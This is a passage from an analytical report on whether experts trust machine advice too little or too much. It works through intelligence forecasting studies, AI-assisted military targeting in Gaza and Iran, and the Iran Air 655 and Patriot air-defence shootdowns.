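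Some of the answers fit the accounts of misjudgment and blame. One interviewee had ignored the forecasts while working as an analyst and admitted to seeing them as a pastime for bored colleagues. Another thought that middle managers feared scored forecasts because the forecasts would "create accounts of where they were inaccurate". The market also gave a junior analyst's opinion the same standing as a senior analyst's, which threatened people who had built careers on their expertise.

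Another reason agencies reject better forecasts is lack of interest, which is sometimes justified. One interviewee argued that few major decisions depend on whether a risk is 20% or 40%. Suppose evacuating an embassy does 1 unit of harm and failing to evacuate before an attack does 10. Evacuation is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 10%, so both forecasts favor it. If evacuation does 3 units of harm, the threshold is 30%, and only the 40% forecast favors it. Better forecasts therefore matter most for close decisions, and the market's questions may not have been about close decisions.

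The 8% for transparency probably understates the problem. Samotin and colleagues based these categories mainly on answers to a question about how to make new forecasting programmes permanent, which would tend to draw answers about budgets and sponsors. When they asked what a report should include alongside a crowd forecast, most interviewees wanted an explanation of the method. One said that policymakers struggled to interpret a probability without the reasoning behind it. The tradecraft standards may therefore have mattered more than the table suggests.

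Sixty percent of the interviewees supported requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Others feared that this would become a formality. Many thought it would be enough for one senior official to ask for the forecasts regularly, because analysts would then have a reason to consult them.

### Experts who discount advice from anyone

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) measured what national security professionals did when given advice, whereas interviews rely on what officials believe about their colleagues' motives. They recruited 70 professionals, mostly US government employees and contractors, and 301 members of the public from an online labour platform.

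Everyone estimated a person's weight from a photograph and gave probabilities for three events. These were Tesla delivering more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016, a North American or European government imposing sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of that year, and Britain formally starting to leave the EU before July 2017. They then saw advice and could revise their answers. The advice was the same for everyone, but some people learned that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a person. The researchers measured how far each answer moved:

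weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Someone who first estimates 30%, sees advice of 54% and settles on 42% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice.

The public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from a person. The professionals gave little weight to either, less than the 0.3 weight typical in research on advice. The two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate when the advice came from a person, but the public's were more accurate when it came from an algorithm, because the professionals made so little use of it.

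The result shows that expertise can make people worse at using a good forecast, but it is limited evidence of algorithm aversion. The professionals also discounted human advice, so they might have treated a colleague's forecast no better. The loss of accuracy is also based on only three events. On the sanctions question, the advice gave a 12% chance, but the event happened two days before the deadline, so anyone who ignored the advice and kept a higher estimate did better. The source of advice affected the groups' accuracy differently, but this difference was only just statistically significant.

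In one of the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, overconfidence made people less likely to choose the model. It would also explain why experts discount advice from every source. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports overconfidence in the judgments of about 2,000 national security officials.

### How imagery analysts used an AI system's counts

In one experiment reported in Stephen Hood's *The Devil You Don't Know* (2023), a National Intelligence University monograph, professional imagery analysts counted four-door cars in blurry satellite photographs with help from what they believed was an AI system. Some saw only the system's count, while others saw statistics from six models and a rule for picking the best one.

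Analysts who saw the statistics were more accurate, with an average error of about 3.9 cars, compared with 6.1 for the others. But they didn't follow the system's count any more closely, so they can't have improved by deferring to it. Hood suggests that the detailed format may have improved their cognitive performance, although they were no more engaged than the others. He describes experts' engagement with the more sophisticated system as "grudging". However, the monograph reports in one place that the detail reduced their dislike of the system and in another that it increased it.

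In the second experiment, 124 business analysts and editors at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery counted errors in written passages. Half of them could choose between the simple and the detailed version of the advice, and about two-thirds of that half chose the simple one. Of those given a choice, 89% finished the task, compared with 45% of the others. This resembles the finding that people accept a model more readily if they can adjust it slightly. But because so many people in the group without a choice dropped out, comparisons of accuracy between the two groups are unreliable.

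Neither experiment shows experts rejecting more accurate advice. Hood generated the "AI" counts at random around the correct answer, so they were right on average but no help in judging any particular image. An analyst who gave them little weight was behaving sensibly.

The political scientist Christopher Whyte has studied a different risk: that human oversight makes people less careful. In experiments on cyber conflict published in 2023, he found that people with technical expertise were better at judging how useful and credible an AI system's input was. Believing that a person was also involved weakened this advantage and made people willing to act on less information. An agency that advertises its human checks could therefore make its readers less critical of AI-assisted analysis.

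### Blame for misses and blame for false alarms

Tetlock and Mellers argued in *American Psychologist* in 2011 that the way politicians punish intelligence failures makes forecasting worse. After an agency misses a threat, critics accuse it of failing to piece together the evidence, and it becomes quicker to raise the alarm. When it then raises a false alarm, critics accuse it of exaggerating, and it becomes more reluctant to warn. Tetlock and Mellers call this cycle "accountability ping-pong". The attacks of 2001 and the Iraq estimate of 2002 are examples of the two errors.

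Changing the threshold for a warning reduces one kind of error and increases the other, but it does not make anyone a better forecaster. Suppose 10 of 100 suspected weapons programmes are real. An agency that is reluctant to raise alarms warns about 15, of which 6 are real, so it misses 4 and raises 9 false alarms. After a public scandal over a miss, it warns about 45, of which 9 are real, so it misses 1 and raises 36 false alarms. Its ability to tell real programmes from harmless ones is the same before and after the scandal.

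An agency's most recent error would affect how willing it is to rely on a model. After missing an attack, an agency has reason to distrust a model that gives a low probability of an attack and to welcome one that gives a high probability, however accurate each has been. After a false alarm, it has reason to do the reverse. Neither the interviews nor the experiments test this prediction, but it fits the logic of blame avoidance.

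Vague wording gives analysts some protection from blame. If they write that they "cannot rule out" an attack, they can defend the report whether or not the attack comes. A model's estimate of a 15% chance is harder to reinterpret later. Analysts may also hedge more when their forecasts get more scrutiny. Mandel cites his earlier work with Alan Barnes, which found that forecasts more important to policy were more underconfident, and he suggests that pressure to answer for them may be the reason.

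Tetlock and Mellers want politicians of all sides to agree in advance on how to score forecasts, and to keep the estimate of a risk separate from the choice of how much risk is acceptable. An agency could then show that it had estimated a 15% chance of an attack and that ministers had decided to act only above 20%. This would protect analysts from some unfair blame, but it would also expose those whose probabilities were consistently poor, and ministers would have to defend the 20% threshold.

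### Where agencies use AI in 2026

Agencies have been more willing to let AI sort information than make judgments. NSDPI's *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI* (2026) describes a University of Virginia conference in April at which Wayne McCool, a former senior official, noted that much of the intelligence community had used AI for years for tasks such as making maps and digesting large volumes of data. Another panellist, Amy McAuliffe, argued that no AI system could yet explain its reasoning well enough to justify confidence in its conclusions. Language models can write an explanation for a forecast, but it may not describe how the model produced that forecast.

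In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 national security professionals, and 61% named intelligence analysis and threat prediction among the military's best opportunities for AI. In written comments, many doubted that current systems were reliable and wanted AI to support human judgment without replacing it. Some also complained that the government had no independent means of testing AI systems. Without such tests, officials can't tell whether their caution makes their analysis less accurate.

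The best-known public comparison of human and AI forecasters is ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute. It uses questions about events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have read the answers. In October 2025 the institute reported an average squared error of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, and 0.101 for the best language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Models were already more accurate than the general public, and the institute projected that they would match superforecasters around late 2026. Models have improved a great deal since, so superforecasters may no longer be ahead.

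Superforecasters are a demanding standard, and most analysts would probably score worse on the same questions. But analysts have secret sources, and the test doesn't show how much those sources improve a forecast or how well a model would use them.

Even if an agency keeps AI out of its judgments, AI may still influence policymakers' decisions. At the Virginia conference, Rebecca Hersman warned that policymakers frustrated by intelligence that comes without an explanation may consult their own language models. They would then rely on a forecast that no analyst had checked against classified evidence.

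### A fair test of analysts, models and both together

Mandel proposes giving the same questions to the market and to analysts working in their usual way, some answering in approved verbal terms and others in numbers. The same design would work for AI. An agency could collect forecasts on the same day from analysts alone, from a model alone and from analysts who have seen the model's forecast. It should give some models only public information and others the classified file, to show whether any advantage the analysts have comes from their sources or their judgment.

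The questions must concern future events, because a language model may have read how an old crisis ended. A court, by contrast, can apply a new formula to old bail cases. The agency should also take its questions from policymakers' real requests, because a forecaster who can choose the questions will avoid the hard ones.

An agency would need many questions to compare forecasters reliably. The statistics in Stastny and Lehner's study imply that 99 were enough to detect the market's lead of 0.114, but that reliably detecting a lead of 0.03 could take up to about 700. Even then, an average score wouldn't show much about how well someone predicts rare disasters. Someone who always puts the chance of a surprise attack at zero will score almost perfectly until one happens, so the agency should score its most serious warnings separately. It would also have to allow for warnings that prevent the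 events they predict. If a government reinforces its border because analysts predicted an invasion, and the invasion never comes, the forecast may still have been right when they made it.

To find out whether analysts improve on the model when they depart from it, the agency should compare the analysts' errors with the model's on the questions where their forecasts differ most. It could also test for fear of blame by letting a random half of the analysts submit their forecasts confidentially, while the others sign theirs and send them to their managers. If those who sign depart from the model more often, or hedge more, without being more accurate, fear of blame is probably making their forecasts worse.

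## Whether officers trust machine advice on targets too little or too much

Some intelligence work ends in a recommendation to bomb a particular person or building. Software now produces many of these recommendations, and an officer still approves or refuses the strike. Shereshevsky (2026) writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that legal scholars often assume officers will approve the recommendations automatically, usually without evidence of how officers behave. For example, Dorsey and Bo (2025) dispute the common view that such software merely assists a human decision in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*. Shereshevsky has a stake in the argument because he co-wrote an experiment that found the opposite of automatic approval.

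### An experiment with Israeli military personnel

Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close copy of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published online in July, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants assessed simulated strikes, with intelligence from either the AI system or human analysts.

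Officers were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from people than when it came from machines. The gap was wider when the strike would do a lot of harm to civilians. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. The abstract reports "strong" evidence of aversion but doesn't give the size of the gap. A sample of this size can reveal fairly small differences, so the gap may be small even if the evidence for it is strong.

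Shereshevsky says that giving participants more detailed information "eliminated" the gap, while the abstract says more cautiously that explanatory features reduced the aversion. Participants seem mostly to have doubted advice that they couldn't check. A wish to keep control can't explain the gap, because they made the final decision both when the intelligence came from AI and when it came from analysts. And someone who objected on principle to killing on a machine's advice would presumably still object after seeing the evidence.

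*AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), a post on Schneier's security blog, reproduces the abstract. A reader of the paper adds there that only the second experiment included the detail, as three pieces of source data. If so, participants were not randomly assigned to see the detail, and some other difference between the two experiments may have helped to close the gap. The same reader reports that men, conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes.

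A difference in approval also doesn't show who decided better. Trusting an AI system less than an analyst is a mistake if the two are equally accurate, but not if the system has a worse record. A higher approval rate isn't an improvement in itself either, because explanations made people trust wrong advice more in several of the experiments Green reviewed.

### Nine thousand civilians and 236 cadets

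In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser then gave its own identification, and the participant could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They made its advice right or wrong at random.

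Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least background in AI changed their answer after 20% of the AI's identifications. The rate was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. They conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that more knowledge corrects this.

However, changing an answer is not automation bias if the advice was right. The participants also did little better than guessing, averaging 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when tossing a coin would have got 2.5. They therefore had little to lose by taking anyone's advice.

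Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted errors only in the five easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%.

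The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one described as still in testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a person. The public hardly responded to the description. A sensible officer should give more weight to a well-tested adviser, as the cadets did, but the description was misleading because advisers described either way were equally likely to be wrong.

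Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI explain the cadets' lower error rate, but acknowledge they can't prove it. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the results suggest training against automation bias could work. But the study compared cadets with the public, not with untrained cadets, and the two groups differed in other ways. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public 52%. The cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT. The gap in error rates remained after adjusting for practice scores, background in AI, age and sex, but this adjustment can't account for the three years between the surveys.

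### What the 44% figure for aversion measures

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion, which they define as rejecting correct advice, in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's. Both groups therefore seem to have been far more inclined to refuse good advice than to accept bad advice, although the number of trials suggests a different explanation.

The percentages appear to cover all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start, although the paper describes the analysis as limited to trials in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of a round included AI advice, so about 524 of the 1,180 trials should have had it. The percentages are based on 516. Advice that is right or wrong at random contradicts a first answer only half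 the time, however good the cadet is, so limiting the analysis to contradictions would have left only about 260 trials.

About 258 of the 516 would have had correct advice. The study counts 229 cases of aversion, which would mean cadets rejected 89% of the correct advice. The figure is probably so high because the paper defines following advice as switching to match it. A cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

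If that is how the count works, even a cadet who always followed the AI's advice would look averse. Suppose cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as in practice. The advice is correct in half of all trials, and in 77% of those the obedient cadet is already right and has nothing to change. That cadet would get an aversion score of about 39%, compared with 50% for a cadet who ignored all advice.

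| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| First answers right, judging by practice | 77% | 52% |
| Aversion score if everyone always obeyed the AI | 39% | 26% |
| Aversion score if everyone always ignored it | 50% | 50% |
| Aversion score reported | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets' score is about halfway between the two extremes, which would mean that they accepted about half of the corrections they needed. The public's score is much closer to the top, which would mean that they accepted about a fifth. So although the two scores are nearly identical, the cadets may have accepted a much larger share of the corrections they needed.

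These estimates are rough. They imply that cadets accepted a needed correction in only about 29 trials, and chance could easily have made the number of trials with correct advice 20 higher or lower. First answers were probably also less accurate than during practice, when nothing was hidden and there was no time limit. The researchers recorded every first answer, so they could resolve this by counting only the trials in which correct advice contradicted the first answer.

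The result on wrong advice is more reliable, because anyone who followed wrong advice must have abandoned a right answer. In a separate analysis of only the trials with wrong advice, the predicted error rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. People may still refuse good advice more readily than they accept bad advice, but the 44.4% is not evidence of it. It is also not evidence that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias left their aversion unchanged.

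Calling any of this aversion is also a problem, because the AI was right half the time on a question with two answers, no better than a coin toss. A cadet who was right 77% of the time would have fallen to 50% by always obeying it. The participants had no way of knowing how accurate the AI was, but anyone who could do the task was better off ignoring its advice.

Other military research finds neither deference to AI nor strong aversion to it. In experiments that Dobos and colleagues describe for the Australian Army Research Centre, AI input made no detectable difference to decisions, apparently because participants trusted what they could see for themselves. Paul Lushenko surveyed American officers about AI-enabled weapons and decision aids. He varied nine attributes, including how the military would use the technology and who would oversee it, to see which made service members willing to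 work with it, as he explains in the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*. Kahn and colleagues summarise his research as showing that military personnel trust AI in theory but are conservative about how it should be used and overseen.

### Reports of fast approvals in Gaza

Accounts of the war in Gaza describe officers who were much less cautious. Lavender, an Israeli system, gives each Palestinian a percentage score for the likelihood of belonging to a militant group, according to the NZ Herald. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) reported that the army had used it to mark people as suspects with little human oversight. According to a Utrecht University blog, the evidence came from six intelligence officers, one of whom recalled spending 20 seconds on each target, and the system had marked 37,000 people at its peak. Another source, quoted by Common Dreams, said that a person had to verify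 the target "for just a few seconds". Officers mainly checked that the target was male, and did not have to examine the raw intelligence.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) describe Lavender as a database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence, according to Sharma in the *Journal of Defence Studies*. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible. The software could be a useful first step, depending on whether analysts investigated each name before it reached the people who planned the strikes.

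Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong. Citing a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence level commanders had agreed to accept. If they are right, the officers may not have trusted the machine too much. An officer who approves every name above a set score because the rules say so is following a policy, and the commanders who chose the score are responsible for the resulting errors.

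The list of 37,000 names was short enough to allow checks longer than 20 seconds. Checking every name for 20 seconds takes about 206 hours. Ten minutes each would take about 6,170 hours, which 50 officers working eight-hour days could finish in just over two weeks. If the checks were as short as the officers said, somebody had decided how many people to assign and how quickly they had to finish.

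The documentary *NAZA*, named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, revived the argument in September 2026. Its directors say it shows that the killing of civilians was calculated and intentional (Abraham and Szor, 2026, *‘NAZA’*). The film draws on 24 anonymous Israeli military and intelligence personnel, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* gives the army's position that air force and legal officers take part in targeting decisions and that the army has called off lawful attacks to spare civilians.

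The opinion piece *NAZA’s allegation of a system* (Grobman, 2026) argues that the film's witnesses saw intelligence and casualty estimates that fed into decisions, but not the decisions themselves. Another, *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* (Zlochin, 2026), makes a similar objection. This is reasonable, since someone who checks names may never learn what a strike commander did with them. But the army's reply also relies largely on unnamed officials, and neither side gives figures for how often commanders refused a target.

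According to the NZ Herald, reports to senior Israeli leaders did not specify whether intelligence came from human analysts or machines. In *Black Box Warfare*, participants knew the source and trusted the AI less. This difference could reconcile the experiments with the testimony, because a commander who doesn't know that a machine chose the target can't distrust the choice for that reason.

### Maven in the war with Iran

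In the 2026 war with Iran, American commanders relied on the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and uses AI to help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that before the war, an army corps with 20 people using Maven had performed about as well as a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. During the war, information that once took hours or days to reach senior commanders reportedly reached them in minutes. The United States struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the military used Maven together with Anthropic's model Claude, according to The Conversation's *US military leans into AI for attack on Iran*.

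That is one target every 86 seconds, but we can infer little from this rate about how long anyone spent on each. Fifty teams working in parallel would have had 72 minutes per target, and planners may have chosen many of the targets before the war. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) rejects the claim that people approved strikes in seconds without meaningful review. Georgia Tech (2026) also stresses how many people it takes to run the targeting process. Neither source gives approval times, so they don't establish that the review was careful.

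More time might not have prevented the mistaken strike on the girls' school, unless an officer had used it to check how old the data was.

### Why a survey may not predict a campaign

Participants in an experiment can refuse a target without consequences, but officers in a war may face demands from commanders and politicians for more targets. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026), an opinion essay that accuses Israel of genocide, repeats an account from the newspaper *Yedioth Ahronoth*. According to that account, the army's chief of staff told the cabinet two days into the war that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. The army said it had attacked 15,000 by the 35th day, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. An officer under that kind of pressure may approve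 targets quickly without trusting the software much.

The aircraft experiments limited how long participants could look at each picture, but participants had no queue of hundreds more and no daily quota. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that when armed forces reward speed and volume, AI narrows a commander's options before the commander knows there is a choice. An experiment in which people answer yes or no about a single target does not test this earlier narrowing.

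Trust also grows with experience. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera that found people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An officer who has seen 300 good recommendations in a row may barely look at the next one. The West Point study couldn't produce that habit with ten rounds of advice that was wrong half the time. It also couldn't detect errors of omission, such as failing to notice a danger that the system never flagged.

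Not all of these differences would make officers more careless in war. An officer who knows that real people will die may take more care than someone filling in a survey. The experiments are good evidence that military personnel do not automatically defer to AI, but weak evidence about how they behave after weeks of approving strikes.

### More targets, even with careful officers

Shereshevsky thinks the number of targets is a greater danger than over-trust. The laws of war forbid some attacks, such as deliberate attacks on civilians, but they don't require an army to attack every lawful target. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they couldn't find and strike every target. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, another legal scholar, argue that producing targets faster removes this limit on what armies can find and strike, so destruction can grow without any single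 strike breaking the law.

total civilian harm = (number of strikes) × (average civilian harm per strike)

In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts find 100 lawful targets a year, while an AI system finds 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If officers are so wary of the system that they refuse 90% of its targets, they still approve 1,825, about 18 times as many as before. Even if each strike kills one civilian on average instead of four, civilian deaths rise from 400 to 1,825 a year. The reported increase in targets in Gaza was even larger. Tech Brew cites a former IDF chief of staff who said that one system could generate about 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 a year before.

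Letting an officer veto each strike does little to limit the scale of the killing, because the officer sees one target at a time and may judge every one correctly. Ben Daniel makes a similar point when he writes that we can learn little about that scale from a human signature on each strike.

Shereshevsky acknowledges that this part of his argument is theoretical, and he leaves open whether an army without such systems would have caused much less destruction. The exchange in the Israeli cabinet supports both answers. The chief of staff's reply that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets suggests that the shortage was a real limit. But Netanyahu then said he didn't care about targets and told the army to bring down buildings, which suggests that it might have bombed as heavily without approved targets.

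As one remedy, Shereshevsky and Shany propose stricter rules for strikes that rely on AI. The law could presume a strike illegal if expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed numerical limit, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Armies would have to agree on what counts as high value, and the rule could encourage an enemy to hide more fighters among civilians.

### Records that would settle the question

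Targeting software could log most of what is missing from this dispute.

| Record for each proposed target | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Whether the reviewer knew that AI had proposed it | Whether aversion was possible at all |
| Time spent, and which underlying files the reviewer opened | Whether the review was real or nominal |
| Every later check, with approvals and refusals | Whether a 20-second check was the only one |
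| The score and casualty limit that commanders had set | Whether errors came from trust or from policy |
| Targets still waiting, and any daily quota | Whether pressure changed the decisions |
| What was really there, as a separate team later established | Whether approvals and refusals were correct |

The last record is the hardest to get. The separate team should not see the software's score, or it may repeat the software's mistake. It should also investigate a random sample of refused targets, since otherwise nobody learns how many refusals were right. Checking refusals is easier here than in a bail court, because other intelligence may later show who lived in a house that the army didn't bomb.

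With these records, an inspector could compare AI and human recommendations that had turned out to be equally reliable. Officers trusted the AI too little if they refused its recommendations more often than the analysts', and too much if they approved its wrong targets more often than the analysts' wrong targets. The inspector could then compare quiet days with busy ones, or the weeks before and after commanders lowered the required score, to see how much of the difference came from the officers rather than their orders.

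## What happened when air defence crews followed or overruled the machine

An officer who doubts a bombing target can often ask for another check, but an air defence crew may have only minutes or seconds before an approaching aircraft or missile can strike. Crews therefore leave at least part of the work to software. Several crews have shot down the wrong aircraft, and inquiries into those cases show what the software contributed and how people responded to it.

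### From radar track to launch

A radar detects an object and follows it as a track, with a position, course, speed and altitude. The software or the crew then classifies the track, for instance as an aircraft or a ballistic missile, and identifies it as friendly, hostile or unknown. Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) helps with this by sending a radio query, which an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. On US warships in the 1980s, a Mode II reply indicated a military aircraft, but any aircraft could send a Mode III reply. A missing reply may mean that the aircraft is hostile or that equipment has failed. The last step is deciding whether to fire.

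Crews can choose how much of this to automate. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, ranks threats but fires only with a person's approval, which is a consent rule. In automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it, which is a veto rule and delegates the decision. Crews of the US Navy's system, Aegis, can similarly let it label tracks by location, speed and transponder reply, or let it fire by itself at threats that meet criteria they have set, according to a 2024 brief by Kahn and colleagues for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

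### Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. At 10:17 local time an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The ship's radar detected it almost at once, 47 nautical miles away and approaching. Seven minutes later the Vincennes shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs those minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

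As the aircraft crossed the coast, an operator labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy". About three minutes after take-off, another operator reported a Mode II code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner never sent that code. The operator had selected the airliner on his screen, but the device that read transponder replies had to be adjusted by hand and was still set to the distance of Bandar Abbas. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground there, and unusual atmospheric conditions carried the signal to the ship. A crew member then tagged the track "F-14" on the large display in front of the captain, Will Rogers.

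The crew sent repeated warnings on two distress frequencies. The airline pilots did not answer, probably because they were busy with the climb and air traffic control. One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. He had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away, but he waited when it reached that distance.

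When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed the report on without looking at the console in front of him. He later said he "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Rogers fired when the aircraft was about 10 miles away.

| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported by the crew |
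|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbed steadily to 13,500 feet | Descending, at about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder | Mode III code 6760 throughout | Mode II code linked to F-14s |

One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and loose equipment to the control room floor. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats and had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. The large displays could not show altitude. Navy medical specialists suggested that the petty officer had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Some of the crew's memories also came from after the missiles hit. The aircraft did pass through 7,800 feet, but only as it fell towards the sea.

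*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of accidents with air defence systems, describes another possible source of confusion. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number, and the old number went to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who entered the old number would have read another aircraft's altitude and speed. The Navy's timeline shows that one operator called up the old number for five seconds, when it belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. That speed is close to the 445 knots the crew reported, but this operator was not the one who reported the descent.

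### Whether Aegis identified an airliner

The 2026 West Point paper by Kahn and colleagues uses Flight 655 as an example of algorithm aversion. It states that Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. Its source is the CSET brief, which makes the same claim about the identification, but the Navy's investigation doesn't support that claim.

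Aegis established where the aircraft was, how fast it was flying, that it was climbing and that it was sending a Mode III code, but not what kind of aircraft it was. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The ship's radar operators couldn't tell a large aircraft from a small one. The Mode III code didn't prove that the aircraft was civilian, since Iranian military aircraft sometimes used such codes and followed civilian air routes. The crew entered the only identities recorded for the track, "unknown-assumed enemy" and "F-14".

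A weaker version of the claim is correct: the crew had accurate data that counted against an attack, and some of them reported the opposite. The investigating admiral thought that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied on Aegis alone. The admiral's superiors disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal, while Crowe doubted that it would have been decisive either way.

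Even so, Flight 655 is a poor example of algorithm aversion. Aegis made no recommendation that the crew could override, and the air-threat adviser never looked at his console, so he didn't knowingly choose his colleague's report over it. The belief that the aircraft was an F-14 began when the crew, trusting one device too much, attached its reading to the wrong aircraft.

With a correct label, Rogers would still have had to judge whether the aircraft was about to attack. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft 150 times. Iranian military aircraft received 125 of those challenges and airliners two, so Rogers had some reason to expect a military aircraft. But the last confirmed Iranian air attack on shipping had been in February, so apparently none of those 125 aircraft had attacked a ship. The risk was higher than usual on 3 July, because the Vincennes was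 already under fire and Iranian fighters had taken off during a naval battle in April.

How sure a captain should be of an attack before firing depends on the harm each kind of error would do, as does the threshold for releasing a defendant. Firing reduces expected harm when the probability of an attack is above *a* / (*a* + *b*), where *a* is the harm from shooting down a harmless aircraft and *b* is the harm from failing to stop an attack.

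Rogers knew that holding fire could get sailors killed. In May 1987 the captain of USS Stark watched an Iraqi jet approach and decided not to engage it, and its missiles killed 37 sailors. If wrongly holding fire kills 37 people and wrongly firing kills 290, a captain should be about 89% sure that an aircraft is attacking before shooting at it. If an attack could kill as many people as the airliner carried, the threshold drops to 50%. After the Stark attack, the Navy gave captains more freedom to fire first, which lowered the threshold but did not make it easier to tell airliners from fighters.

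The frigate USS Sides was about 18 miles away and had no Aegis system, but it received data from the Vincennes. Its captain judged the aircraft harmless, partly because it emitted no military radar signals and because F-14s had little ability to attack ships. Some of his crew thought it was a civilian flight. His judgment was more accurate, but his ship wasn't in a gunfight and the aircraft wasn't flying towards it.

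The investigators recommended no punishment, but Crist gave the air-threat adviser a letter of censure, and the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn. The investigators proposed design changes, such as showing altitude on the large displays and making the transponder reader follow the selected aircraft automatically. The second change would have prevented the error behind the F-14 report more reliably than any amount of crew vigilance.

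### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the invasion of Iraq, Patriot itself misclassified targets in two engagements that killed three airmen. The system took a British Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and a US unit shot it down. About a week later, US units shot down a Navy F/A-18 after the system reported a ballistic missile. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the war. Nine destroyed ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, a fratricide rate of 18%.

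The Tornado was returning to base in March 2003 when a Patriot crew sent it an IFF query and got no reply. Its flight path met the system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew fired, as the rules allowed in self-defence. The British Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that the criteria were too broad and that the crew had about a minute to decide. It concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because its flight path was about to change. Waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a missile aimed at their radar.

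Commanders responded by ordering units to keep their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this precaution failed on 2 April. Electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", apparently meaning only to prepare. The batteries below him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no missile to intercept, and the interceptor's own seeker picked up the F/A-18 instead.

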